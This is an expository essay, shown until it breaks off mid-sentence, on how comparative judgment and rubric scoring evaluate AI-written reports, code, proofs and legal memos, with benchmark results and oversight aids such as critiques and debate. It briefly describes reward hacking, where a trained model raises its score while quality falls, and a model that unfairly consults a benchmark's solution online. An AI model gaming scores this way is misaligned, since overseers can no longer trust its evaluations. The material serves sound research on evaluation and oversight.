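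Five experts with postgraduate degrees each read three reports at a time and ranked them by overall preference, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of the resulting 600 pairs, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0 per cent. That figure treats a pair as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. The researchers say that giving half credit for such pairs raises agreement to 82.9 per cent, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5 per cent. If the researchers actually gave full credit, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17 per cent of pairs.

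Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing. It was 73.1 per cent for two systems of very different quality, but 55.3 per cent for the best two. Some of the disagreement arose because the experts valued different things in a report. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

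The experts and the benchmark ranked the same system first and the same one last out of six. They disagreed most about Elicit, a commercial system that the experts placed fifth and the benchmark second. The rank correlation between preferences and benchmark scores was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which they suspect made Elicit's harder to read.

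They conclude that preferences are better suited to ranking systems than to assessing single reports. Correlations across only six systems can't establish this on their own, especially when the result depends so much on one system. The conclusion is still plausible, because averaging over many reports cancels much of the random error in individual verdicts.

A second exercise gives more direct evidence about diagnosis. Experts judged each report on the benchmark's four measures before ranking the reports overall. *Near-experts* judged reports on questions in or close to their field, and *deep experts* judged reports on questions they had written themselves, ideally from their own research. For each measure, the table shows how often the AI grader's scores for a pair of reports agreed with the expert's overall preference and with the expert's own judgment of that measure.

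| AI grader's measure | Near-experts, overall preference | Near-experts, same measure | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Answer recall shows the problem most clearly. When the experts were asked whether a report covered everything they expected, they agreed with the grader on well over half the pairs, but their overall preferences agreed with it on only a quarter. The experts could judge completeness, but nobody could have inferred that judgment from their preferences. An overseer who wants to know whether a report left something out therefore has to ask experts that specific question.

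Asking takes longer. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, while judging them on the four measures and then ranking them took 90.

The measures of citation quality improved less, partly because each expert chose which claims to check and the AI grader often chose others. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the grader had also checked. They agreed with it 69 per cent of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the grader had accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

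The AI grader's overall score matched 65.0 per cent of the near-experts' preferences and 57.3 per cent of the deep experts'. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the grader judges like a general researcher and misses what a specialist would see. That may be true, but the near-experts judged only 60 pairs and the deep experts 75, on different questions, and chance could easily produce an eight-point gap.

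### Professional work next to an expert's version

Comparison can reveal more when judges have plenty of time and must explain their choices. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals turn real work from 44 occupations into tasks, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled versions, one by a human expert and the rest by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two judges agreed 71 per cent of the time.

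The main result is the share of tasks on which a model's version beats or ties the expert's. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6 per cent. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version that ranks models in Elo points, which are Bradley–Terry scores in different units. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44 per cent of comparisons against Sol. AI graders can make these comparisons. *WorkFactory* (2026) prompts its grader to pick the better submission or declare a tie, and to list up to ten decisive differences.

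A win rate counts every loss equally, however serious the fault. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked more experts to classify the GPT-5 versions that had lost. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23 per cent, the new expert thought the model's version was better.

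According to the judges' written reasons, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. A new prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout faults, raised its win rate by five points. Appearance may also have helped Claude Opus 4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that its win rate was 14 per cent on plain text, 46 per cent on PDFs and 48 per cent on slides. The tasks differed between formats, so layout may explain only part of this difference. A client also has good reason to prefer slides that are easy to read.

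As models improve, checking takes up more of the expert's time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a task when an expert reviews the model's version and redoes the work if it is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

Here *w* is the chance that the version is good enough. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the task and 109 to review a version. If *w* is 39.0 per cent, GPT-5's win rate in the paper, redoing failed work averages 246 minutes per task, more than twice as long as reviewing. If ties also count as good enough, *w* is 84.9 per cent and redoing averages 61 minutes, less than reviewing. An overseer would then be tempted to review less carefully and would miss more serious mistakes, whose harm the formula leaves out.

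### Code that works and code that maintainers accept

Programmers often compare code without setting out to judge it. The editor extension in *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows two ways to complete a piece of code, one above the other in random order, and counts the one the programmer accepts as the winner. This collects votes during real work with almost no extra effort. However, a programmer in a hurry may accept the first suggestion without reading the second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore discards every vote for the first suggestion.

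Users can also judge what a program does without reading its code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collects 6,858 votes from people who asked two anonymous models for a website and chose the site they preferred. The researchers kept a vote only if the person had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. That is enough time to notice a broken button or a dull game, but probably not to discover that a site stores passwords insecurely. Using a site for longer still wouldn't show that its code is hard to change.

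*PaperBench* (2025) uses itemised grading instead. An AI agent has to reproduce the research in a published AI paper from scratch, and the paper's authors helped to validate the rubric. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes the rubric as a weighted tree of pass/fail criteria that an AI grader applies. Suppose the method branch has a weight of 2 and the evaluation branch has a weight of 1. If the code passes one of two equally weighted method checks and every evaluation check, it scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/3, or 67 per cent. The tree shows which check failed. A lighter version of the benchmark checks only whether the code implements the paper correctly, without running it.

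Automated tests are an incomplete answer key for code because they cover only part of what maintainers want. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes meant to fix real problems in their projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They decided whether to accept it and gave their main reason if they refused.

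The reviewers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between them. Some refusals were for poor style, but others were for code that failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review.

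METR measured the maintainers' inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. With only 47 changes, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, which would put that model's adjusted rate between about 43 and 63 per cent.

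The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and the human-written changes averaged about 90 per cent. Reviewers thus mostly recognised good work but disagreed over the final details, and a yes/no verdict turns these small differences into opposite results.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. In METR's sample, the tests had rejected an acceptable change in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests.

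Human reviewers miss or tolerate faults too. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects accepted 73.5 per cent of AI-written changes meant to tidy up code. Many of the accepted changes introduced quality warnings from an automatic checker, and some introduced security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. Such warnings can be false alarms, so this does not prove that the reviewers were wrong, but an overseer could easily add "no unexplained security warnings" to a rubric.

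Reviewers may be harsher when they know that an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept changes without asking for more explanation, once the changes had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher. The effect was no smaller among more experienced reviewers. METR avoided this problem by hiding the author from reviewers.

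Contributors don't learn what to fix from an ordinary refusal either. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed most of the contributions without comment.

With its FrontierCode benchmark, the coding-agent company Cognition tries to turn maintainers' judgment into rubrics. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers labelled each criterion as either a *blocker*, meaning they would not accept code that failed it, or a lesser sign of quality. Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

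Such a rubric can catch a fault that a user comparing two versions of a program would not see. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker. For multi-line warnings, the model used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The screen output is the same, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

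Each task took its author more than 40 hours, so all 150 took over 6,000. Task authors spent part of that time trying to defeat the rubric, writing a bad solution to see if it could pass and a valid but unusual one to see if it would fail. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric separated them. Lu and colleagues say they could not check a scoring rubric by looking at solutions one at a time, because they had to see whether better solutions scored higher than worse ones. Comparative judgment thus helped validate the rubric, which could then score new code without further comparisons.

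In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on the full FrontierCode benchmark and 13.4 per cent on its 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to a model that unfairly consults the solution online. A judge who saw only the finished code could not detect this through either comparative judgment or rubric scoring.

### Proofs

A proof with one false essential step doesn't prove its conclusion, however good the rest is, whereas an essay with one weak paragraph may still be a good essay. Suppose a 20-step proof divides both sides of an equation by *x* − *y* in a case where *x* and *y* may be equal. If the other 19 steps are correct, the proof would score 95 per cent on a rubric that gave equal credit for each step, even though the result is unproved unless the author can repair the faulty one.

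Overall comparison can be even worse at catching such a step. Suppose judges compare a plain, sound proof with a polished one that contains a false step. Each judge has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the error and, having noticed it, picks the sound proof. Judges who miss it pick the polished proof 70 per cent of the time. The sound proof then wins

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

of the comparisons, and a majority of 17 judges picks it only 31 per cent of the time. Yet the chance that at least one of the 17 notices the error is 1 − 0.8¹⁷, or 98 per cent. The panel almost certainly contains the information it needs, and the vote throws it away. If the organiser asks judges to report errors, one judge's discovery can settle the matter. Judges will also report errors that are not there, so someone has to check each report.

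Competition markers use a scheme that takes account of which steps are essential. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each problem is worth seven points, awarded for particular advances towards a proof. A complete argument with a small, repairable gap can lose a single point, while one that depends on a false central claim may earn almost nothing. The marker still has to decide whether a gap is small. The scheme also has to allow for unexpected solutions, which strict tests for code can fail to do.

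With step-by-step labels, a judge marks each step of a proof as correct or incorrect, which locates the fault precisely. A proof is valid only if every step is correct, so an average of the step scores would be badly misleading. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰). Step labels also miss omissions. If a proof handles positive and negative numbers correctly but omits zero, every step is correct and the missing case has no step to label, so the judge needs a separate criterion for completeness.

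Mathematics educators have used comparative judgment mainly to assess explanations of ideas. *Comparative Judgement in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Hamilton, 2021) reviews this research, including a 2014 study by Jones and Alcock in which calculus students wrote a page about the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of a function. The calculus students, mathematicians and social science students then compared the answers for conceptual understanding, with each group judging separately.

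The social scientists had studied no mathematics beyond GCSE level, yet their scale had the highest reliability coefficient of any group, at 0.97, though the platform's adaptive pairing probably inflated that figure. Their scores correlated with the mathematicians' at 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the calculus students. Scores from two halves of the mathematician group correlated at 0.86. Judges who knew more mathematics therefore agreed more closely with the mathematicians, but the reliability coefficients did not reflect this difference.

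Interviews showed how weak some individual judgments were. Judges chose one answer from each of three pairs and said how confident they were. The researchers scored each choice from −3, for a confident choice that contradicted the experts' ranking, to 3, for a confident choice that matched it. The average was 2.14 for mathematicians, −0.44 for calculus students and −0.33 for social scientists. Only 19 people took part, but the result suggests that an overseer shouldn't rely on one non-expert's choice just because a large panel of non-experts does reasonably well.

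Even the experts found some comparisons awkward, such as choosing between an answer that omitted partial derivatives but was otherwise correct and one that covered everything with small errors. Either choice is defensible when the answers are explanations. In a proof, however, an omitted case may invalidate the argument while a small slip is harmless, or the reverse, and judges who are asked only which proof is "better" aren't told which flaw matters more.

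Judges may also skip parts of long work. In another study that Hamilton describes, examiners comparing 47-page exam papers read only some questions, such as the first few or the longest. Their scores still had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the rubric scores, because a student who is good at some questions is usually good at others. But the other steps of a proof don't reveal a false one, so a judge who reads only some of the pages may miss it.

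Davies, Alcock and Jones asked students to summarise a proof in 40 words or fewer, then had judges compare the summaries. The comparisons measured how well students had understood a proof already known to be correct. Comparative judgment suits this task better than it suits checking whether a proof is valid, because a good summary depends on what the student selects and emphasises.

An organiser can adapt comparative judgment by ranking the criteria. Hamilton describes a global health course in which an answer that met the first criterion always beat one that did not, and finds this odd because the losing answer could be far better in every other respect. For proofs, it makes sense to put validity first and compare clarity only between valid proofs. But the judge then has to check each proof separately before comparing them, so most of the work is no longer comparison.

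A computer can sometimes check whether a proof is correct. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in large networks, and that the proof-checking language Lean later verified it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians intended. After that, judges can compare proofs for clarity or insight without worrying that the more elegant one is wrong.

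### Help for judges who cannot check the work alone

As AI systems take on harder work, fewer people can judge it unaided. Huyen notes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's mathematics, but few can do so at doctoral level. Likewise, a fluent summary of a book may be wrong in ways that only someone who has read the book would notice. Showing two outputs instead of one to a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge may help them spot a contradiction, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to resolve it.

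An expert can pass on some of that knowledge in a rubric, but how much this helps depends on how the expert words the criteria. A non-expert can do little with "the argument is rigorous" but can look for "the proof treats the case *x* = 0". FrontierCode has a good example of a specific criterion. It checks whether a model's own tests are meaningful by running them on the original program, where they should fail because the fault is still there. Anyone who can run a program can apply that criterion, although it might take an expert to think of it.

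PaperBench similarly uses a rubric to transfer knowledge from a paper's authors to an AI grader that did not do the research. In both cases a machine applies the expert's rubric, so neither shows how accurately a non-expert person would apply the same criteria.

Experts don't always write the best rubrics, either. Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank three rubrics for each of 25 questions by coverage and usefulness. One was written by people, one came from a single language model, and one combined points that a model had extracted from several reports. The combined rubric won 70 per cent of its comparisons, against 40 per cent for the single model's and 28 per cent for the human one. However, ranking by coverage favours longer rubrics. The experts also didn't test whether the rubrics they preferred led to more accurate scores.

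An AI can also help judges by writing a critique that points to a possible fault and explains it. Part of the Allen Institute study shows how judges respond to such explanations. The researchers took 20 reports on which the experts and the AI grader disagreed strongly and highlighted 151 passages where the two differed over relevance. The experts saw the grader's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the grader's or call the difference subjective. They judged one report at a time, criterion by criterion.

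Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdicts about equally often, in 15 to 17 per cent of cases. The explanation persuaded the near-experts, who knew less about the question, to switch to the grader's verdict significantly more often. The deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

The experiment cannot show whether that made the near-experts more accurate, because nobody had established which verdicts were right. They may have learned something, or they may have given way to a confident explanation. In the citation study, the same grader usually erred towards accepting claims that researchers thought unsupported, so a judge who deferred to it would risk accepting more of them too. Critiques are safer when the judge can verify them, for example when they quote the source sentence that contradicts the report. Judges should also record a verdict before reading the critique,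 so that the overseer can see how often critiques change their minds.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which has the better case. The judge compares arguments about the work rather than two pieces of work. Debate is attractive mainly because it can narrow the question. If one system says that a 200-step proof is valid and the other says that step 143 is false, the judge may be able to settle the dispute by checking that step alone.

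This works only if the critic can find the false step and the judge can understand it once it is isolated. Some judgments become harder when broken into parts. Huyen gives the example of chess, where it is easier to see who won a game than to say how good a single move was. A research strategy may be similar, while a judge can usually check a proof one step at a time. The debaters' skill also matters, because a judge who can't check the disputed step may choose the more persuasive speaker, as the judges in the earlier example chose the more polished proof.

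Researchers have often tested debate on questions with known answers, such as comprehension questions about a story that only the debaters can read, which lets them count the judge's mistakes. An overseer can run a similar test by planting errors in reports, programs or proofs that experts have checked, then giving each group of non-experts a rubric, a critique or a debate. The overseer would then compare the share of planted errors each group finds and the number of sound passages it wrongly rejects to see which kind of help works best.

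## Can either method show that an output is good enough, and why?

Neither method can show on its own that an output is good enough. Comparative judgment needs an output that someone has already accepted as good enough, and rubric scoring needs a justified pass mark and a rule for fatal faults. Rubric scoring is the better starting point for explaining why an output is good enough, because it records how the judge applied each criterion.

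### The better of two bad memos

Suppose ten lawyers compare two memos on whether a client can still sue. Both memos give the wrong deadline, but memo A is better organised, and nine of the ten prefer it. The Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the gap would be the same if both memos were excellent and received the same votes. The partner in charge cannot learn from the ten choices that neither memo is fit to send, or that the deadline is the reason.

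An overseer can instead ask judges directly whether the work is acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on remote work, told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would. They agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether an AI system had done a job acceptably, and 56.9 per cent of the time on which of two AI outputs was better. Judging acceptability also took less time, averaging 11.4 minutes compared with 17.4 minutes for choosing the better output.

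The gap in agreement may overstate the advantage of the direct question. If almost all the work is unacceptable, evaluators agree easily. Two who each rejected 97 per cent of it at random would still agree 94 per cent of the time. The comparisons also allowed ties, and evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9 per cent of the time.

### A high score with a fatal fault

A rubric can fail in the opposite way, by passing a memo that nobody should send. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, weights its criteria from −3 to +3, with −3 for the worst errors, such as one that "completely invalidates" the reasoning. If a legal rubric used the same range, it might have ten criteria worth 2 points each and deduct 3 points for a wrong deadline. A memo that met all ten criteria but got the deadline wrong would score 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, well above a pass mark of,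 say, 70 per cent.

A veto criterion changes the result. If a wrong deadline means automatic failure, this memo fails whatever its total score. A plainer memo that misses three criteria but gets the deadline right scores 14 out of 20 and just passes.

Nagl describes a Polish study where this kind of failure occurred. An AI grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam in public procurement law. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a veto would have helped, but it could have only if the grader had noticed the errors.

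Examiners also disagree about which errors should be enough on their own to fail a script, so Nagl recommends defining them before grading starts. Keeping the list of these vetoes short reduces wrongful failures. If a rubric has five vetoes and the grader wrongly applies each one, independently, to 3 per cent of sound memos, about 14 per cent of sound memos will fail. Harvey's takeover task treats all 57 criteria as vetoes, while FrontierCode limits vetoes to faults that would make a maintainer reject the code.

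The pass mark also needs justifying, because nothing in the rubric makes 70 per cent the right figure. One approach is to score memos that experts have already accepted or refused, then set the mark according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose sending a bad memo is ten times as bad as having a lawyer redo a good one. Accepting a memo is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 91 per cent (10/11) chance of being good, so the pass mark should be the score at which experts accepted about 91 per cent of past memos.

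A pass mark can be unsafe even when the grader agrees closely with experts. Nagl points out that a grader can correlate perfectly with experts while giving every answer three points too many. The ranking stays the same, but some answers that should fail will pass. In one study Nagl cites, updates to AI models changed how severely they graded by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. An overseer should therefore recheck the pass mark whenever the model behind the grader changes.

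A total can also mislead when a good answer legitimately skips a step. Suppose a rubric gives four points for deciding whether a claim is out of time and six for calculating damages. A memo that argues convincingly that the claim is out of time earns the first four points and has no damages to calculate. It gets 40 per cent if marked out of ten, but if marked out of four it gets 100 per cent for much less work than other memos needed. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a rule for such cases, and found no study that tested whether AI graders of legal answers handle them correctly.

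### How exam boards turn comparisons into standards

Exam boards have to keep a grade at the same standard when this year's paper is harder or easier than last year's. In England they mainly use statistics that keep the share of students who get each grade roughly constant. This prevents grade inflation but can hide a real improvement. According to *Improving awarding*, Ofqual tested comparative judgment partly to detect such changes.

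Examiners compare scripts from the two years without seeing the marks, and analysts work out which marks represent equal quality. In a simple version, the formula is

log-odds that this year's script wins = *c* + *k* × (this year's mark − last year's mark)

Suppose the comparisons give *c* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.2. When two scripts have the same mark, this year's script wins about 65 per cent of the time, so this year's paper was probably harder. The two scripts are equally likely to win when this year's mark is three lower. If last year's boundary for a grade was 62, this year's should be 59.

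The comparisons move the boundary, but the marks still come from a mark scheme, so errors in those marks carry over. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* (2022) gives the extreme case in which an examiner who was ten marks too harsh marked all the sampled scripts from one exam. The estimated link between the two exams would include that error.

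*A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 trials at the exam board OCR. Most used a simplified design in which nearly every script appears only once, because the analysis depends on how marks relate to quality, not on an accurate score for each script. A typical simplified exercise took about 30 hours in total, with six judges working five hours each. Designs that reused each script many times took 46 to 139 hours and were no more precise.

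The trials estimated 36 grade boundaries. On average, the estimates were below the actual boundaries by 1 per cent of the paper's marks, but individual estimates were up to 8 per cent too high or too low. Six actual boundaries fell outside the 95 per cent confidence interval, compared with about two expected by chance, but none was more than two marks outside. The intervals were wide, at around 5 per cent of the marks either way, or four marks on an 80-mark paper. In autumn 2020, when the usual statistics were unavailable because of the pandemic, OCR relied mainly on comparisons to set boundaries in three qualifications. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help set GCSE grade boundaries* describes this as probably the first such use.

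The actual boundaries may have been wrong, so closeness to them is limited evidence. Ofqual's *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025) provides a better check. It used England's National Reference Test, whose booklets share questions, so statisticians can establish how hard each booklet is. In 17 exercises, examiners compared scripts from different booklets.

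For English writing, the comparisons came within one mark out of 25 on average, but the two booklets were equally hard, so the judges had no difference in difficulty to detect. In mathematics, the average error was between one and two marks out of 50. The mathematics booklets differed by about two marks at most, so assuming they were equally hard would have worked about as well. When the booklets differed by more than 1.5 marks, judges usually didn't fully allow for the difference and gave too much credit to work on the easier one.

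An overseer can borrow the method by adding an anchor to the set, such as a memo that experienced lawyers agree is just good enough to send. If a new memo beats the anchor in seven of ten comparisons, the case for accepting it is still weak, because a memo of the same quality as the anchor would do at least that well 17 per cent of the time. Nine wins would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of an equally good memo doing at least that well is only about 1 per cent. The Ofqual result suggests taking the anchor from the same task or an equally hard one, because judges may otherwise be too harsh on a memo on a harder question.

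Holmes and colleagues advise choosing anchors that are easy to evaluate and each equally good in all respects. A memo with brilliant analysis and careless citations would make a poor anchor, because judges would disagree about where it belongs. Even a good anchor doesn't replace a veto, because a new memo could beat it on analysis and still give the wrong deadline.

### Rating against benchmark texts

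Judges can also score each new piece by comparing it with several anchors. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, tested this on 183 short texts in which Belgian primary school children explained to an alien what a school is. Two university students rated every text against five benchmark texts, which had scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. Two other groups of six students, one trained and one untrained, compared the texts in pairs. Each text appeared in about 15 comparisons.

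The average of the two benchmark ratings had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the trained comparison group and 0.79 for the untrained one. Each student worked for about 4 hours, so benchmark rating took about 8 hours in total and each set of comparisons took about 24. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the trained group's scores and 0.81 with the untrained group's.

These results favour benchmark rating for producing a ranking. However, Bouwer and colleagues standardised each rater's scores before calculating reliability, which removes any consistent difference between harsh and lenient raters. That difference matters when a fixed score decides who passes.

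The students also compared the benchmark texts, so the researchers could see where each one fell on both scales. They converted the trained group's scores to the same units.

| Benchmark text | Score on the rating scale | Score from comparisons | Percentile among rated texts | Percentile among compared texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70 | 74 | 5 | 5 |
| Low | 85 | 94 | 14 | 33 |
| Average | 100 | 98 | 40 | 43 |
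| High | 115 | 111 | 90 | 76 |
| Highest | 130 | 121 | 100 | 93 |

Two methods can agree closely on the ranking of texts but disagree about how many are good enough. Both methods put the benchmarks in the same order, but if a school used the low-quality benchmark as its pass line, about 14 per cent of the texts would fail under benchmark rating and about 33 per cent under comparison. This is partly because benchmark raters scored many texts near the middle of the scale. The comparisons also placed the low and average benchmarks only 4 points apart, while the rating scale set them 15 apart.

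Bouwer and colleagues describe a two-stage design that could reduce this problem. Judges first compare texts in pairs, and the organiser uses the results to choose benchmarks spaced along the scale. Individual raters then score new texts against those benchmarks. Most of the work is in the first stage, which has to be repeated for each genre or task. Benchmarks for merger memos would be little use for scoring a litigation brief. Someone still has to decide which benchmark is good enough.

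### Explaining a verdict and hearing an appeal

A person whose work fails may want to know why, and may think the judges made a mistake. Holmes and colleagues accept that comparative judgment is harder to audit than marking, where annotations show how the marker awarded marks. Judges could write a reason for every choice, but someone would then have to collate a very large number of comments.

They also argue that such reasons may not be necessary, because many judges contribute to each piece's position and so there is no individual decision to appeal against. This is a reasonable answer to someone who suspects one harsh judge, but a poor one to someone who says the panel missed something, because a majority can outvote the one judge who noticed it.

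Some examiners doubt that the public would accept the argument. Walland (2022), in *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, interviewed 15 GCSE English examiners who had tried both methods. Most were fairly or very confident in the results of comparative judgment, and several liked that no single examiner decided a student's mark. But one could not imagine telling a parent that the result was "a gut feeling". Another said it was sometimes possible to decide after a paragraph or two. A third wondered whether examiners would choose less carefully when they shared the responsibility and were anonymous.

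Written reasons can be uninformative under a rubric too. One of Walland's examiners admitted searching the mark scheme for phrases to justify a mark, and found the resulting comments rather meaningless. An auditor therefore needs to check reasons against the work, and the two methods leave different records for doing so.

| What the auditor wants to know | Comparative judgment | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
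| What standard applied? | A short instruction and any anchors | Criteria, weights, vetoes and pass mark |
| How did judges apply it? | Each pair, choice and judging time, and each judge's fit to the model | A verdict on each criterion, ideally with a quoted passage |
| What happens if a verdict was wrong? | New comparisons, which can shift other scores too | New points for that criterion |

Nagl proposes that an AI grader quote the passage that earns each point, and that a program check that the quotation appears in the answer. A person still has to judge whether the grader has interpreted the passage correctly and whether the passage deserves the points, since a writer may, for example, state a rule only to reject it. The log should also keep the rubric and model versions, the grader's original proposal, and every human change with its reason. If an examiner corrects the rubric, the correction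 has to apply to everyone's work.

These proposals partly reflect the law on exams. In Germany, candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for a grade, but not a reason for every point, and examiners must reconsider the grade after a substantiated objection. Nagl reviewed sources up to October 2026 and rated eight ways of grading legal answers against eight requirements. Pairwise comparison fails the requirements for reasons, feedback and the examiner's control of the result. AI graders with a task-specific rubric do better on all three but fail on resistance to manipulation. The ratings are one person's reading of uneven evidence, and Nagl acknowledges that working on rubric graders may have influenced them.

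### Combining the two methods

Nagl objects to bare preferences rather than to comparison itself, so giving comparative judges a rubric is a natural remedy. One study in the review tested this with GPT-5 on 205 student scripts from four American law exams. GPT-5's scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Using the rubric to compare scripts in pairs did no better than using it to score them.

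A rubric may also fail to decide the comparison. Suppose memo A is accurate but unclear, memo B is clear but inaccurate, and the rubric lists both criteria without weights. Either memo could win, depending on which criterion matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six AI graders, without extended reasoning, on 1,345 such conflicts. The graders handled clear cases correctly, but in 9 to 81 per cent of the conflicts, depending on the grader, they picked a winner that the rubric did not support. Often they favoured the output that met more criteria. An explanation that cites only the rubric would then omit the rule the grader used to choose. A rubric should specify which criteria take priority, or allow the judge to report that the rubric does not settle the choice.

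Judges can also compare two outputs on each criterion separately. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes a method that does this for each learning outcome in a course and combines the results with weights. The overseer can then see that a memo lost on accuracy but won on clarity, but not whether either memo was accurate enough. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by prompting an AI grader for three verdicts on every criterion: whether A passes, whether B passes, and which is better. For the two memos that both give the wrong deadline, the grader could prefer A and still fail both. In the fullest version, judges compare each answer with anchors and give a reason for each criterion. Nagl found no tests of this version on legal answers.

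Using comparisons to train rubric markers has produced disappointing results. Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, trained ten history examiners both in the usual way, by practising marking with the mark scheme, and in a new way, by ranking essays from best to worst before learning to assign marks. After each kind of training, the examiners marked 50 essays, each out of 50. Their marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 3.78 after the usual training and 4.33 after the ranking exercise. Nine of the ten also found ranking slower. There were signs that ranking improved agreement on the very best essays for one question and the very worst for the other. The examiners knew the usual procedure better, which may have put ranking at a disadvantage.

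Screening with a rubric before comparing looks more promising, because rubrics are better suited to checking whether outputs are acceptable and comparisons to ranking them. Suppose an overseer has 100 memos and wants the best few. At the Cambridge examiners' speeds, marking each memo once with a simplified rubric would take about 5 hours. If 20 memos pass, comparing them with one another until each has appeared 20 times would take another 12 hours. Comparing all 100 memos equally often would take about 61 hours and could still put an unacceptable memo first.

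The saving depends on the screen being accurate. A good memo that the screen wrongly rejects never reaches the comparisons, so a lawyer should read a random sample of the rejected memos. The memos that pass will be closer in quality than the original 100, so their ranking may be less reliable than a ranking of all 100. Nagl lists grading that combines a rubric with a pairwise component among the designs that still need testing.

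## What happens when a model is trained on the judgments?

When a developer trains a model on judgments, the model adapts to the judge, so a flaw in the judging that is too small to matter in a ranking can come to dominate the outputs. Ranking a set of memos doesn't change them, but training changes what the model writes. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model may have learned to do whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Researchers call this *reward hacking* if the score goes up while the quality goes down.

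### Two ways to turn judgments into rewards

People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers automate the judging. If they have pairwise preferences, they train a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*. For each pair that people have compared, the program tries to reduce

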